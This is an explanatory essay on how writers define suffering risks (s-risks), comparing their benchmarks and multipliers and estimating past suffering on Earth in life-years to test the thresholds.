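# Definitions and size thresholds for suffering risks

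## What a suffering risk is and how the definitions are worded

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a vast scale. One example is a civilisation that spreads through space and keeps enormous numbers of beings in misery. Writers on the long-term future agree on the general idea but disagree about how much suffering qualifies. Some count a scenario only if its suffering would far exceed everything that has happened on Earth. Others compare it with the suffering they expect the future to contain anyway, and still others mean futures so bad that human extinction would be preferable. The choice of definition affects which scenarios count as s-risks, and therefore how probable s-risks appear to be.

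### Why the concept exists

Earth can hold only so many people and animals at once, and this has so far limited how much suffering there can be. Space settlement would lift that limit. So would digital minds, meaning minds that run on computers instead of brains, if such minds can feel anything. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, cite published estimates on which a single star could support 10²⁵ minds and humanity could eventually reach tens of millions of galaxies. Suppose that one mind in a billion around one such star had a miserable life. That would make 10¹⁶ miserable lives. For comparison, DiGiovanni, in *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* (2023), puts the number of land animals killed for meat at about 70 billion in 2020, so it would take some 140,000 years of slaughter at that rate to reach the same count. (This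 compares head counts only, and ignores how long each life lasts and how bad it is.)

A large population is not necessarily an unhappy one, so the argument cannot rest on population size alone. Baumann (2017), an introduction to the subject, adds an analogy with factory farming. Most people who eat meat don't want animals to suffer, but the cheap way of producing meat happens to involve a great deal of suffering, and too few people care enough to stop it. Baumann thinks the same combination of technical capacity and indifference could recur with far larger numbers of beings that are harder to empathise with than chickens.

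In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) had already listed several ways that suffering could arise on a vast scale. Settlers might seed other planets with wildlife that suffers. Scientists might run simulations so detailed that the simulated creatures feel pain. Advanced software might contain "suffering subroutines", parts of a program that resemble the pain processes of animal brains closely enough to suffer. Tomasik also allowed for sources nobody has thought of yet. Baumann (2017) points out in *S-risk FAQ* that spreading wildlife requires neither AI nor digital minds, so the concept of a suffering risk does not depend on machine consciousness.

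### Existential risk and Bostrom's grid

Much of the vocabulary for suffering risks comes from the older concept of existential risk. In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Examples would be an asteroid that killed everyone or a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow.

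Bostrom sorted risks on a grid by scope and severity. Scope is how many individuals an outcome would affect, and severity is how bad it would be for each of them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a survey of dangers from AI, describes a version of this grid. Its scope categories are personal, local, global, trans-generational and pan-generational (humanity as a whole, or almost all future generations). Its severity categories run from imperceptible through endurable to crushing. A fatal car crash has a small scope and a high severity, while human extinction is pan-generational and crushing.

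Sotala and Gloor found the severe end of the grid incomplete. People commonly believe that there are fates worse than death, and they cite a study of hospital patients with severe illness in which a majority put some medical conditions, such as being unable to get out of bed, in that class. If this holds for a person, it could hold for a civilisation. Bostrom's chart of 2013 did have a place for "hellish" severity, but no concrete outcome in it. Sotala and Gloor supplied some:

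| Scope | Endurable | Terminal | Hellish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Extinction | Global hellscape |
| Personal | Theft of a car | Death | Long torture, then death |

Max Daniel put s-risks at the same extreme in *S-risks*, a 2017 Center on Long-Term Risk talk. Daniel argued that extinction removes everything valuable from humanity's future, whereas an s-risk could affect all sentient life in the universe and would add things that are bad in themselves. On this account, s-risks are about as severe as factory farming but larger in scope.

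Whether every s-risk is also an existential risk depends on what counts as humanity's "potential". Baumann's *S-risk FAQ* distinguishes four cases. An uncontrolled AI could be both kinds of risk, an empty universe would be an existential catastrophe without suffering, and a utopia would be neither. The fourth case is a civilisation that does well by most standards but runs suffering subroutines because they are useful. One can call this an s-risk but not an existential risk, since the civilisation achieves most of what it could. But somebody who thinks a future fulfils its potential only if it is free of severe suffering will count every s-risk as an existential risk. Daniel first presented s-risks as a subclass of existential risks, then added a qualification in June 2019, with the example of a universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness. The entry *Risks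 of astronomical suffering* on the discussion site LessWrong still presents them as a subclass.

David Althaus and Lukas Gloor wanted a separate term because of such mixed cases. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), they object that Bostrom's definition covers both extinction and vast suffering, and that many people use "existential risk" to mean only extinction. Their example is an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future with 10³⁵ happy ones. They call this an s-risk even though there is only one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones and humanity's potential is hardly reduced.

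A footnote credits Tomasik with having "essentially coined the term" and dates his essay to 2013, but he first wrote it in December 2011 and made major updates in 2012 and 2013. The phrase about astronomical suffering came from the essay's title, and the shorter labels "suffering risks" and "s-risks" came from Althaus and Gloor in September 2016. According to the same footnote, Bostrom has used "hyper-existential catastrophe" for the idea. The 2016 essay, Daniel's talk and the paper by Sotala and Gloor all came from one small organisation, the Foundational Research Institute, which later became the Center on Long-Term Risk. That probably explains why several of the definitions below differ by only a word or two.

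### Five things a definition has to settle

The most extreme s-risks are recognizable without a definition. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, asks readers to imagine a world about as terrible as a world can be, containing only torment and cruelty on an astronomical scale, and then one that is at least a little less terrible. The second world would still be an s-risk. A definition has to set the point at which a world is no longer terrible enough to count, which requires settling five matters.

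A definition of a suffering risk (s-risk) has to name the thing at risk. Althaus and Gloor refer to events, Daniel (like Sotala and Gloor) to an adverse outcome, and other writers to scenarios or to what the future contains. This choice affects which suffering counts. Only the suffering an event adds counts towards that event, while a scenario or a whole future includes all the suffering in it, whatever the cause. A very large and mostly pleasant future could therefore qualify even if no single calamity occurs. Writers also use "s-risk" somewhat loosely, for either the chance of an event or the event itself. Althaus and Gloor define s-risks as risks of events, while Baumann's introduction applies the name to the events.

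A definition of suffering risks has to specify what kind of suffering counts. Several definitions include the word "severe" or "intense", which amounts to a severity floor, a minimum intensity below which suffering does not count, though what "severe" means is a separate problem. Others use no such adjective. DiGiovanni writes mostly about suffering that is intense and involuntary, but adds in a note that the definition does not depend on whether the suffering is involuntary.

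The benchmark is the amount of suffering with which one compares the scenario's suffering. The most common choice is all suffering on Earth so far. Without a benchmark, a reader who knows only that the suffering would be "astronomical" cannot check whether a given case qualifies, because the word suggests great size but doesn't specify an amount.

A benchmark is of little use without a multiplier, which sets how many times the benchmark, or what fraction of it, the suffering must reach. "Vastly exceeding" is an informal multiplier. Suffering slightly above the benchmark is clearly too little to meet it, but it is unclear whether ten times the benchmark is enough.

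The word "risk" implies some chance that the thing will happen, but no writer discussed here sets a minimum probability. Probability can also enter a definition through its benchmark, if the benchmark is an expected value. As DiGiovanni explains, the expected value of a quantity is its average over all the possibilities, each weighted by its probability. For example, a ticket with a 1 in 100 chance of winning 500 euros has an expected value of 5 euros. Baumann's introduction uses expected value, calculated as scope times probability, to measure how seriously to take a risk that already counts as an s-risk.

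With these settled, most of the definitions fit one general form. A scenario is an s-risk if

S ≥ k × B

or in words, if S is at least k times B. S is the amount of suffering that counts, in the event or the future under consideration. B is the benchmark and k the multiplier. Their product is the cutoff, the least amount of suffering that makes a scenario an s-risk.

In an invented example, all past suffering on Earth is 100 units and k is 10. The cutoff is then 1,000 units, and an event that would cause 600 units falls short. Now suppose the benchmark is expected future suffering, with a 10% chance that the future holds 50,000 units and a 90% chance that it holds 1,000. The expected amount is 5,000 + 900 = 5,900 units. If "significant" means at least a tenth of that, k is 0.1, the cutoff is 590 units, and the same event qualifies. With other numbers, the cutoff based on past suffering could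 easily be the lower one. The second case also has a k smaller than one, which would make no sense in a definition that uses the word "exceeding".

The formula looks more exact than the literature is. S and B have to be in the same unit, which requires adding up pains of different strength and length across humans, chickens and possibly computer programs. None of the definitions gives a method for this. In a note on a related question, DiGiovanni mentions intensity of experience and the energy a brain uses as possible units, but does not develop either idea.

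### The wordings side by side

The comparison also includes *'S-risks'*, a short profile of the field that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours published in 2022, and Baumann's 2022 book on s-risks, whose definition Knutsson quotes. Althaus and Gloor have two rows because their essay has had two definitions. The essay's page, last edited in August 2019, now has the revised one. Baumann's *S-risk FAQ* gives the revised wording in its first answer and the original further down.

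| Source | What is at risk | Suffering that counts | Benchmark (B) | Multiplier (k) | Part played by probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomasik, 2011 | Space colonisation and its results | All | None; "astronomical" | None | None |
| Althaus and Gloor, 2016 original | Events | All | All suffering on Earth so far | "Vastly exceeding" | None |
| Daniel, 2017 | An adverse outcome | Severe | All suffering on Earth so far | "Vastly exceeding" | None |
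| Baumann, 2017 introduction | Events | All | "Anything we've done so far" | "Vastly exceeding" | None in the definition; used to rank risks |
| Sotala and Gloor, 2017 | An adverse outcome | Severe | All suffering on Earth so far | "Vastly exceeding" | None |
| Althaus and Gloor, 2019 revision | Events | All | Expected future suffering that is action-relevant | "Significant relative to" | Weights the benchmark |
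| Baumann's book, 2022, as quoted by Knutsson | Scenarios | Severe | All suffering on Earth so far | "Vastly exceeding" | None |
| 80,000 Hours, 2022 | "Something" that causes suffering | All | All suffering on Earth so far; in a second usage, extinction | "Vastly more"; in the second usage, worse than | None |
| DiGiovanni, 2023 | Events | All in the definition; intense in the discussion | Expected future suffering that is action-relevant | "Significant" | Weights the benchmark |
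| Grey and Segerie, 2025 | Scenarios for the future | All | All suffering in human history; also suffering today | "Vastly exceed"; "orders of magnitude more" | None |

Tomasik's row is nearly empty because the essay has no formal definition and hardly needed one for its purpose. Tomasik asked whether space colonisation would increase or reduce suffering, leaving happiness aside, and put the probability of an increase at about 70%. Because that figure covers an increase of any size, it is not an estimate for s-risks in any of the later senses, all of which require a large amount of suffering.

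No row has a number for k. Grey and Segerie's phrase "orders of magnitude" comes closest, since the plural suggests a factor of at least a hundred. But they are comparing with the suffering that "exists today", which is much less than the suffering of all human history, the other benchmark in their short description. A future could meet one benchmark and not the other.

The benchmarks that refer to the past also differ. All suffering on Earth includes the suffering of every animal that could suffer, even those that lived before humans. "Human history" leaves out those earlier ages and, on a narrow reading, animals altogether. Read literally, Baumann's phrase about what "we've done" covers only harm caused by humans, which excludes most wild animal suffering. He may well not have intended this difference, as the phrase comes straight after a passage on factory farming, and the *S-risk FAQ*,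 from the same year, uses Earth as a whole for the comparison. Still, the three phrases would give very different values for the benchmark B.

Some small differences in wording change which outcomes count as s-risks. Rozas's *Tobias Baumann, Avoiding the Worst*, a review of the 2022 book, describes s-risks as risks that the future contains astronomical amounts of "total suffering". The book's definition, as Knutsson quotes it, says "severe suffering", so the paraphrase drops the severity requirement and would also count a vast amount of mild discomfort. The LessWrong entry replaces "severe" with "intense" and places the suffering in the far future, a condition the other definitions do not state. Sotala and Gloor's description of an "astronomical suffering outcome" has a different timing condition. It requires that a fraction of the population at some point in time alone account for many times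 more suffering than Earth's whole history. Suffering that stayed modest in every century and became vast only when summed over millions of years would seem to fall outside that category, though it could satisfy their general definition.

The 2019 revision did not replace the older wording everywhere. The Center on Long-Term Risk put the revised sentence at the top of Daniel's talk but left the 2017 definition in the body. DiGiovanni adopted the revision in 2023. The Center for Reducing Suffering, a separate organisation that hosts Baumann's essays, has both versions on its site. Knutsson, who is affiliated with it, went back to the comparison with Earth's past in March 2025, and added that futures with many fortunate lives still count as long as they also contain vast severe suffering.

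### Three families of benchmark

The oldest explicit benchmark, and still the most common, is all the suffering that has existed on Earth so far. This historical benchmark gives an absolute threshold, meaning one that doesn't depend on how large or bad we expect the future to be, though nobody knows the amount precisely.

The 2019 revision uses expected future suffering as its benchmark. To calculate it, one would list the possible futures, estimate the suffering in each, multiply by that future's probability and add up the results. Althaus and Gloor restrict the sum to action-relevant suffering, which DiGiovanni describes as suffering over which intelligent life from Earth may have some control. This excludes the suffering of distant aliens whom nothing from Earth can ever reach. The threshold is relative because it rises and falls with the amount of suffering one expects, so two people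 with different forecasts can classify the same event differently even if they agree about the event itself.

The third family of definitions uses the size or value of the future as a benchmark. DiGiovanni's summary uses size, in the phrase "significant relative to the scale of the long-term future as a whole", although the formal definition in the same article refers to expected suffering. 80,000 Hours reports that people who talk about s-risks often mean outcomes worse than human extinction, which is a benchmark of value. Sotala and Gloor give a simple version of the value benchmark. They score a mostly happy life as +1, a mostly unhappy life as −1 and non-existence as 0, and speak of a "net suffering outcome" when the unhappy outnumber the happy at some point in time. If the unhappy are still in the majority when everyone who will ever live is counted, the outcome is "pan-generational".

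Counting lives in this way treats a happy life and an unhappy one as equal and opposite, which many people would reject. The more general version uses an exchange rate, the amount of happiness a person thinks is needed to outweigh a given amount of suffering. If it takes r units of happiness to outweigh one unit of suffering, a future is net-negative when its suffering exceeds its happiness divided by r. This is again close to the general form, with the future's happiness as B and 1/r as k. For a future with 1,000 units of happiness, the cutoff is 1,000 units of suffering at an exchange rate of 1 and 100 units at an exchange rate of 10.

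## Thresholds based on all suffering on Earth so far

Before anyone proposed a cutoff, the word "astronomical" was the only indication of how large the suffering had to be. Tomasik had a physical reason for the word. Life on a planet captures a tiny fraction of its star's energy, so a civilisation that harvested more could run many times more computation than biology does now, up to a limit set by the output of stars. Tomasik argued that total suffering would probably grow too, unless hardly any of that computation involved suffering.

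The word "astronomical" doesn't set a lower limit. Tomasik's examples include the terraforming of Mars, which would add one planet of suffering wildlife, and simulations of "decillions" of simple learning programs that might feel pain. A decillion is 10³³. If each of those programs ran for one second, they would have about 3 × 10²⁵ years of experience in total. Tomasik doesn't say whether Mars alone would count as astronomical, which matters once people want to treat some risks as a separate class.

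In the 2017 talk for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Max Daniel added a lower limit by requiring severe suffering "on a cosmic scale", "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on ...". It is unclear whether "cosmic" is a separate condition. If it is, no amount of suffering confined to Earth can qualify. If the comparison with Earth's past merely explains what "cosmic" means, only the amount matters. Daniel's remark that s-risks threaten all sentient life in the universe suggests the stricter reading, but the looser one gives a threshold that readers can check, at least in principle.

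The threshold is absolute, so it doesn't depend on whether one expects humanity to stay in the solar system or fill a billion galaxies.

Nor does the cutoff depend on what would happen otherwise. Tomasik has an example in which humans who settle space cause half a unit of suffering, while aliens who would settle the same region in their absence cause a whole unit. If such aliens are more likely than not to come, human settlement lowers the expected total. Suppose now that a unit is a trillion times Earth's past suffering. Human settlement still brings about half a trillion times the benchmark, and so it is an s-risk even where it is the better option. (One could read "bring about" as the difference an outcome makes. Human settlement would then drop out if the aliens were certain to come.)

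### How much suffering the past contains

Life-years are a crude proxy for past suffering, where one life-year is one being alive for one year. This measure treats a pleasant year the same as an agonising one, so it overstates the amount of severe suffering in the past, but it still shows well enough which beings account for most of the total.

For humans, the usual starting point is the number of people ever born, which the Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates at about 117 billion. The Bureau's demographers took rough population figures for a dozen dates from 190,000 BCE onwards, assumed steady growth between them, and applied a birth rate to each period. For the periods before 1 CE, they used 80 births a year per 1,000 people, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 10 to 12 years.

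Random Lives' *How many people have ever lived?* (2026) disputes that assumption, having found no documented population that had sustained such a low life expectancy. It instead uses 24 years for farming societies and about 30 for hunter-gatherers, and estimates 66 billion births, with a plausible range of 55 to 82 billion. On that estimate, nearly 13% of all humans ever born are alive today, compared with nearly 7% on the higher count that uses the disputed assumption. *The scope of human experience* (2023), a background report for William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, puts the share at close to one in ten.

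The dispute hardly matters for life-years, which depend on how many people were alive in each year. If lives were shorter, more births were needed to maintain the same population, and the two effects cancel. Adding up the Population Reference Bureau's population figures over all years gives about 2.1 trillion life-years, and the figures from Random Lives give about 1.8 trillion. Eukaryote Writes Blog's *The funnel of human experience* (2018) estimates 1.65 trillion. Multiplying 117 billion births by a life expectancy of 30 gives 3.5 trillion, but these two assumptions are inconsistent. A figure of 2 × 10¹² is close enough for what follows.

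The total for farmed animals is similar. According to DiGiovanni, 70 billion land animals were killed for meat in 2020, up from at least 10 billion a year in 1970. If the rise was steady, about 2 × 10¹² animals were killed over those fifty years. If they lived half a year on average, which is only a guess, their lives add up to about 10¹² years, not counting fish.

Wild animals have existed for much longer than humans. As a placeholder rather than a measurement, we can assume that 10¹³ wild vertebrates, most of them fish, were alive at any time. Over 400 million years they would have lived a total of 4 × 10²¹ years, two billion times the human total. Even if the assumed population is a thousand times too high, their total would still be two million times the human one.

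*The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, 2023) uses about 7,000 measurements from some 500 sites to estimate that the soil holds about 10¹⁹ arthropods, the group that includes insects, spiders and mites. The true number could be half or twice that. Arthropods above ground add little to the count. More than 95% of the 10¹⁹ are mites and springtails, so at most 5 × 10¹⁷ are insects or other arthropods, though people sometimes describe the whole number as insects. If today's numbers held over 400 million years, which is a large assumption, land arthropods have lived about 4 × 10²⁷ years in total. This excludes marine arthropods, whose biomass Rosenberg and colleagues estimate to be ten times higher.

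| Beings counted | Life-years so far | Multiple of the human total |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 2 × 10¹² | 1 |
| Farmed land animals, 1970–2020 | 10¹² | 0.5 |
| Wild vertebrates (placeholder) | 4 × 10²¹ | 2 × 10⁹ |
| Land arthropods without mites and springtails | up to 2 × 10²⁶ | up to 10¹⁴ |
| All land arthropods | 4 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10¹⁵ |

About fifteen orders of magnitude separate the human total from one that includes every land arthropod at full weight. Few people would give a mite's year the same weight as a human's, of course. Let w be the weight of one arthropod-year, with a human year as 1. Leaving out the other animals, the benchmark is then

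B = 2 × 10¹² + w × 4 × 10²⁷

and the two terms are equal when w is 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. Above that weight, arthropods account for most of Earth's past suffering. At a weight of one billionth, the benchmark is still two million times the human total.

The weight could also be zero, if mites feel nothing. A person who is unsure about this has two benchmarks to choose between, one of which may be millions of times larger than the other, and their average matches neither possibility. Tomasik also gives perhaps a 10% chance that, on reflection, he would adopt a view on which large parts of ordinary physics contain suffering. On that view, Earth's past would include the suffering of things that aren't animals.

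DiGiovanni writes that the rise of factory farming plausibly caused a large fraction of all the suffering in Earth's history. This can be true only if the suffering of wild animals counts for very little, whether because they feel little, because most of their suffering is mild, or because one gives it less weight. In these figures, farmed land animals, whose suffering is often severe, account for about a third of the life-years if one counts only them and humans, but less than a billionth if one includes wild vertebrates at equal weight.

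### A cruel regime and the phrase "human history"

A regime that kept ten billion people in misery for a million years would cause 10¹⁶ life-years of suffering, about 5,000 times the human total so far. If only humans count, this vastly exceeds all earlier suffering on Earth.

The result changes when the benchmark covers all animals on Earth. At 10¹⁶ life-years, the regime's suffering is less than the arthropod total if a year of arthropod life has more than 2.5 × 10⁻¹² of the weight of a human year. If "vastly" means a factor of a hundred, the regime falls short of the threshold at any arthropod weight above 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴. If arthropods are given no weight and only vertebrates are considered, the break-even weight is 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, using the placeholder figure. Many people who care about animals would give a year of a wild fish's or bird's life more weight than that, so they would have to conclude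 that a million years of global tyranny is not an s-risk.

Grey and Segerie wrote "human history" where earlier authors had written "Earth". This small change in wording can lower the benchmark by a factor of billions, and the regime easily qualifies under it. The change may also bring the definition closer to what most readers have in mind, since "all suffering on Earth so far" probably makes them think of wars, famines and perhaps slaughterhouses, rather than prehistoric animals such as soil mites.

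Not all of their examples clearly meet their own benchmark. One involves trillions of artificial minds working under terrible conditions. One trillion of them would reach a hundred times the human total in 200 years. In another, civilisations inadvertently create millions of suffering beings inside simulations. A million beings living at normal speed would take two million years to equal the human total, let alone vastly exceed it.

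The speed at which digital minds run greatly affects how soon their suffering could reach these thresholds. Daniel opened the 2017 talk with a scene from the television series *Black Mirror*, in which an operator breaks the will of a digital copy of a woman called Greta by speeding up her time, so that a few seconds for the operator are many months of solitary confinement for the copy. Daniel noted that the story itself is not an s-risk, but would become one if multiplied by many orders of magnitude. If "a few seconds" is five and "many months" is six, one such copy goes through about three million years of confinement in a calendar year. A million copies would pass the human total in about eight months and reach a hundred times that total in just over sixty years. By the human benchmark, then, an s-risk could take place on a single planet within one lifetime, though the suffering of the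 same million copies might be negligible compared with the total for all animal life.

### Duplicate Earths

Using the benchmark usually requires deciding how much weight to give a mite's suffering relative to a human's. These weights cancel in one case, which a commenter described on LessWrong below a research agenda by the Center on Long-Term Risk that at first used the old definition. In this "1950s sci-fi prediction", a slightly more competent humanity settles a great many planets and turns each into something like a copy of Earth. If every copy has about as much suffering as Earth has today, and there are vastly more of them, the future appears to be an s-risk.

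A thousand copies of Earth would eventually produce a hundred times all the suffering on Earth so far, but the time needed depends heavily on whether humans or wild animals dominate the total. Earth's present human population adds about 8 billion life-years a year, so the human total of 2 × 10¹² life-years equals 250 years at the current rate. A thousand planets would reach that total in three months and a hundred times that total in 25 years. If wild animals dominate, the total so far equals some 400 million years at the current rate, and a thousand planets would need 40 million years to reach a hundred times as much. The weight given to a mite doesn't change this last figure as long as mites dominate the total, since the same mites live on every copy. A single copy, such as Tomasik's terraformed Mars, would need 40 billion years, which is longer than the Sun will last.

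The commenter found that the case qualifies but wasn't sure that it should. Bostrom's rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK" outcome, meaning one without existential catastrophe. This future seemed much worse to the commenter than what is possible, but they were "not yet sold" on the idea that it falls below Bostrom's bar. They added that putting it below the bar would not be outlandish either, depending on how bad one thinks life on Earth is now. The definition classes this future as an s-risk whether or not one thinks that life on Earth is worth having on the whole. But a thousand Earths have the same proportion of good to bad as one, so people who think it is worth having will probably welcome more of it, and people who think the opposite will be horrified.

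One can defend that result by treating "s-risk" as a description of the suffering, not a verdict on the whole future. Daniel took this approach in a June 2019 qualification, writing that all plausible moral views seem to agree that preventing the suffering in a mostly happy universe would be valuable, though they disagree about how important it is compared with other aims. The same could hold for the duplicate Earths, since most people who welcomed the thousand planets would still prefer them without the famines and factory farms.

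This defence doesn't remove the commenter's practical worry. The commenter could easily think of clear cases that hardly anyone would want, but found it hard to see where the boundary ran, and so hard to tell how much a concern with s-risks should affect research. Under this definition, an organisation that aims to prevent s-risks might work on preventing torture by hostile powers or on making an otherwise ordinary space-faring civilisation kinder.

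### What happens to the benchmark over time

A benchmark based on all suffering so far grows over time, and how much this matters again depends on who counts. Humans add about 0.4% to their own total each year. Eukaryote Writes Blog estimates that half of all human experience has taken place since 1309, so the human benchmark has doubled since then. The benchmark grows faster if farmed land animals are included at equal weight. Ignoring animals farmed before 1970, the combined total rose from roughly 1.8 trillion life-years in 1970 to 3.1 trillion in 2020. An outcome 150 times the benchmark in 1970 would therefore have been less than 90 times the benchmark in 2020. If all land arthropods are included, the yearly growth is a negligible few billionths.

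A catastrophe already under way has a stronger effect, since it raises the threshold for the next one. Suppose that Earth's past contains 1 unit of suffering and that "vastly" means a hundredfold. A first catastrophe causes 1,000 units, so it qualifies as an s-risk. A second one later threatens to cause 5,000 units. Although it is five times as bad, it doesn't qualify, because past suffering now totals 1,001 units and the threshold is 100,100. If people had prevented the first catastrophe, the second would have qualified.

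Dividing one long catastrophe into several has the same effect. If the million-year regime is a single outcome, it causes 5,000 times the human total. Suppose instead that it is a thousand successive dictatorships, each lasting a thousand years and having its own causes. Each causes 10¹³ life-years of misery, which is five times the human total before the first dictatorship, about 0.8 times the total before the second, and less than half the total before the third. None causes vastly more suffering than had accumulated before it, so whether the million years contain an s-risk depends on how one counts outcomes.

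The words "on Earth" happen to prevent much of this. Read literally, they exclude suffering on other planets or in space, so a catastrophe in a distant galaxy would not raise the benchmark. Baumann's phrase about anything "we've done so far" has no such limit, and neither does "human history", which would presumably continue on other planets. A fixed date would solve the problem more simply, for example by comparing every scenario with all suffering on Earth up to 2017. None of the published wordings includes one, probably because their authors were writing for readers of their own time and not for people applying the definition in the middle of a catastrophe.

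### Reasons for a fixed benchmark

Despite these difficulties, the comparison with Earth's past is useful because it is easy to grasp. Daniel was speaking to an audience new to the subject, and people who have never thought about expected values still have some idea of the suffering that has occurred on Earth. The comparison also makes the scale of an s-risk clear from the start, so listeners are less likely to mistake it for an ordinary disaster.

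The benchmark doesn't depend on forecasts either, although one still has to predict how much suffering a scenario would involve. If new evidence made space settlement look much less likely, the list of s-risks would stay the same and only their probabilities would fall. People who disagree about the future can therefore still agree on which scenarios would count as s-risks. But the benchmark isn't much better grounded in evidence than its rivals, because estimates of how many mites lived 300 million years ago, and of what they felt, are hardly more reliable than forecasts.

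For the largest scenarios, uncertainty about past suffering makes little difference. Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold* estimates that the future contains on the order of 10³⁰ lives in expectation, more than a billion billion times the number of people who have ever lived. The estimate combines a future in which humanity stays on Earth with three in which it spreads through the solar system, the Milky Way or as far as physics allows, and Newberry warns that it depends on several simplifying assumptions. The most demanding count of land animals gives every mite that ever lived as much weight as a human. Even on that count, if "vastly" meant a hundredfold and future lives lasted 70 years, only about 0.6% of the lives in a future of that size would have to be miserable for it to qualify.

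If the benchmark is all human suffering so far, the share of lives needed to reach the threshold falls to about one in 350 million billion. Such a threshold excludes factory farming, as Rozas complains, because it compares new suffering with past suffering, which includes factory farming. Yet nearly any future that is large enough would meet it.

The discussion on LessWrong shows how this threshold affects judgements of probability. A reviewer summarising the research agenda for the *Alignment Newsletter* wrote that there don't seem to be many plausible paths to s-risks, since an AI system indifferent to humans would have little reason to make them suffer. Another commenter thought this was probably false, and attributed the disagreement to using the strict definition. If an intergalactic civilisation spent 0.01% of its resources on programs that suffer, such as simulations of nature or very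 realistic video games, the total would far exceed all suffering on Earth so far. In a future of Newberry's size, 0.01% of the lives would be 10²⁶, about 10¹⁵ times as many as all the humans ever born. The reviewer agreed and said the remark should have been about "the biggest kinds of s-risks", those with widespread optimisation for suffering.

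## Thresholds based on expected future suffering

An absolute threshold puts a future of constant torture and a future of rare headaches in the same class if both are large enough. One critic of the old definition imagined a civilisation that uses most of the stars in many galaxies, where one person in 100 billion gets a headache each year. Suppose it fills ten million galaxies of 100 billion stars each, with 10²⁵ minds around each star, as in the estimate that Sotala and Gloor cite. It would have 10³² headaches a year. If each lasted four hours, they would add up to nearly 5 × 10²⁸ years of headache per calendar year, more than ten times the total life-years of all land arthropods that have ever lived. Daniel's word "severe" would exclude ordinary headaches, but the original 2016 wording lacked it, and the same problem would arise with an equally rare but agonising illness.

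The critic complained that existential risk is defined differently. Bostrom defined it relative to humanity's potential, so every existential catastrophe destroys a large share of that potential. If he had included any loss bigger than all the good that has existed on Earth so far, a delay of a few minutes in settling space would qualify, because it might mean losing one star system out of 10²⁰. The critic called such losses "nano-x-risks" and saw no reason to class them with human extinction.

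The Center on Long-Term Risk's revised definition requires a "cosmically significant" amount of suffering, with significance measured relative to expected future suffering.

### How the definition changed

A public sign that the definition might change came in November 2018, in the Effective Altruism Foundation's *Launching the EAF Fund*. The foundation ran the institute that later became the Center on Long-Term Risk, and the new fund aimed to reduce s-risks from advanced AI. The fund's mission statement at first equated s-risks with "worst-case risks". A reader quoted the 2016 essay's example of a future with 10³⁵ happy individuals and 10²⁵ unhappy ones, and objected that this would be "a pretty amazing outcome", not something to prevent. One of the fund's managers agreed to change the statement, which now refers to "the worst s-risks". The manager added that similar feedback had already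 led the organisation to consider a new definition, and that the term should probably cover only the few percent of scenarios that hold most of the future's expected suffering. This assumes that future suffering is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme cases account for most of the total.

The organisation didn't adopt that formula. The wording it did adopt is on the Center on Long-Term Risk's page for the essay, which is marked "Last edited: August 2019", so 2019 is a convenient date for the revision. The change may have come some months later, though. The page uses a name the organisation took only in 2020, so somebody must have edited the text after August 2019. And in the LessWrong discussion of the research agenda at the end of 2019, one of the agenda's authors said the organisation was still deliberating about the definition.

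Baumann's FAQ, written outside the organisation, shows the change in definition. A copy that he posted online in 2017 gives only the old definition and credits it to the 2016 essay. The current version opens with the new definition and credits the same essay, but its four-way comparison with existential risk still relies on the old one. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Facing Up to the Worst* uses the historical benchmark.

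Gloor later gave two reasons for the revision. First, calling a galaxy-wide utopia with occasional headaches an s-risk could lead people to conclude that somebody wanted to prevent the whole utopia. Gloor says that nobody intended this, but that he and his colleagues had received a lot of feedback over the years that the old definition was off-putting. Second, if the term includes events that wouldn't be a priority even for people who care mainly about reducing suffering, readers may decide that s-risks in general are unimportant.

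The revised essay keeps its original example, but the example no longer clearly qualifies as a suffering risk. Althaus and Gloor think a million to one is far too high an estimate of the ratio of future happiness to future suffering. If a happy and an unhappy being count as equal and opposite, a future with 10³⁵ happy beings should then contain more than 10²⁹ unhappy ones. The event in the example creates another 10²⁵, which adds less than 0.01%. It could still be significant if such a large future is improbable. If that future has a one-in-a-thousand chance and nothing else contributes to expected suffering, the expected total drops to about 10²⁶ unhappy beings, and the event adds a tenth of that.

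### What the action-relevance clause is for

Althaus and Gloor note that there may be far more suffering beyond our influence than within it, so the benchmark includes only action-relevant suffering. Suppose all past suffering on Earth is one unit, and people expect 10 million units of future suffering that agents from Earth could affect and 10¹⁵ units in distant civilisations that they could not. An event that causes 10¹⁰ units would then be ten billion times Earth's past suffering and a thousand times the benchmark, but only 0.001% of all expected future suffering. If the universe contained infinitely many suffering beings, no event could ever be significant relative to the total.

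The clause explicitly restricts only the benchmark, not the event. Under a literal reading, a catastrophe in an unreachable galaxy could therefore be an s-risk, and a very large one, since one would compare it only with the suffering that people can affect. It makes more sense to apply the restriction to both the event and the benchmark. The word "we" should also include our descendants, because the benchmark would otherwise leave out suffering that they could prevent but people alive today can't.

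While people can still prevent a catastrophe, its expected suffering raises the threshold for other risks. Once nobody can stop or reduce it, its remaining suffering is no longer action-relevant and also drops out of the benchmark. The threshold then falls, and smaller risks can become significant again. Under the historical benchmark, by contrast, a catastrophe on Earth raises the threshold permanently.

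The benchmark can be enormous even when restricted to what agents could influence, because remote possibilities of influence count too. The Center on Long-Term Risk's essay mentions in a footnote that a powerful AI might create new universes in pursuit of its goals, and new suffering with them, in the unlikely event that physics allows it. If one gives this a one-in-a-million chance and thinks it would cause 10²⁰ units of suffering, it adds 10¹⁴ units to the expectation, and the event of 10¹⁰ units shrinks to 0.01% of the benchmark. A single speculative scenario can therefore disqualify every other event, including some ten billion times worse than all of Earth's history.

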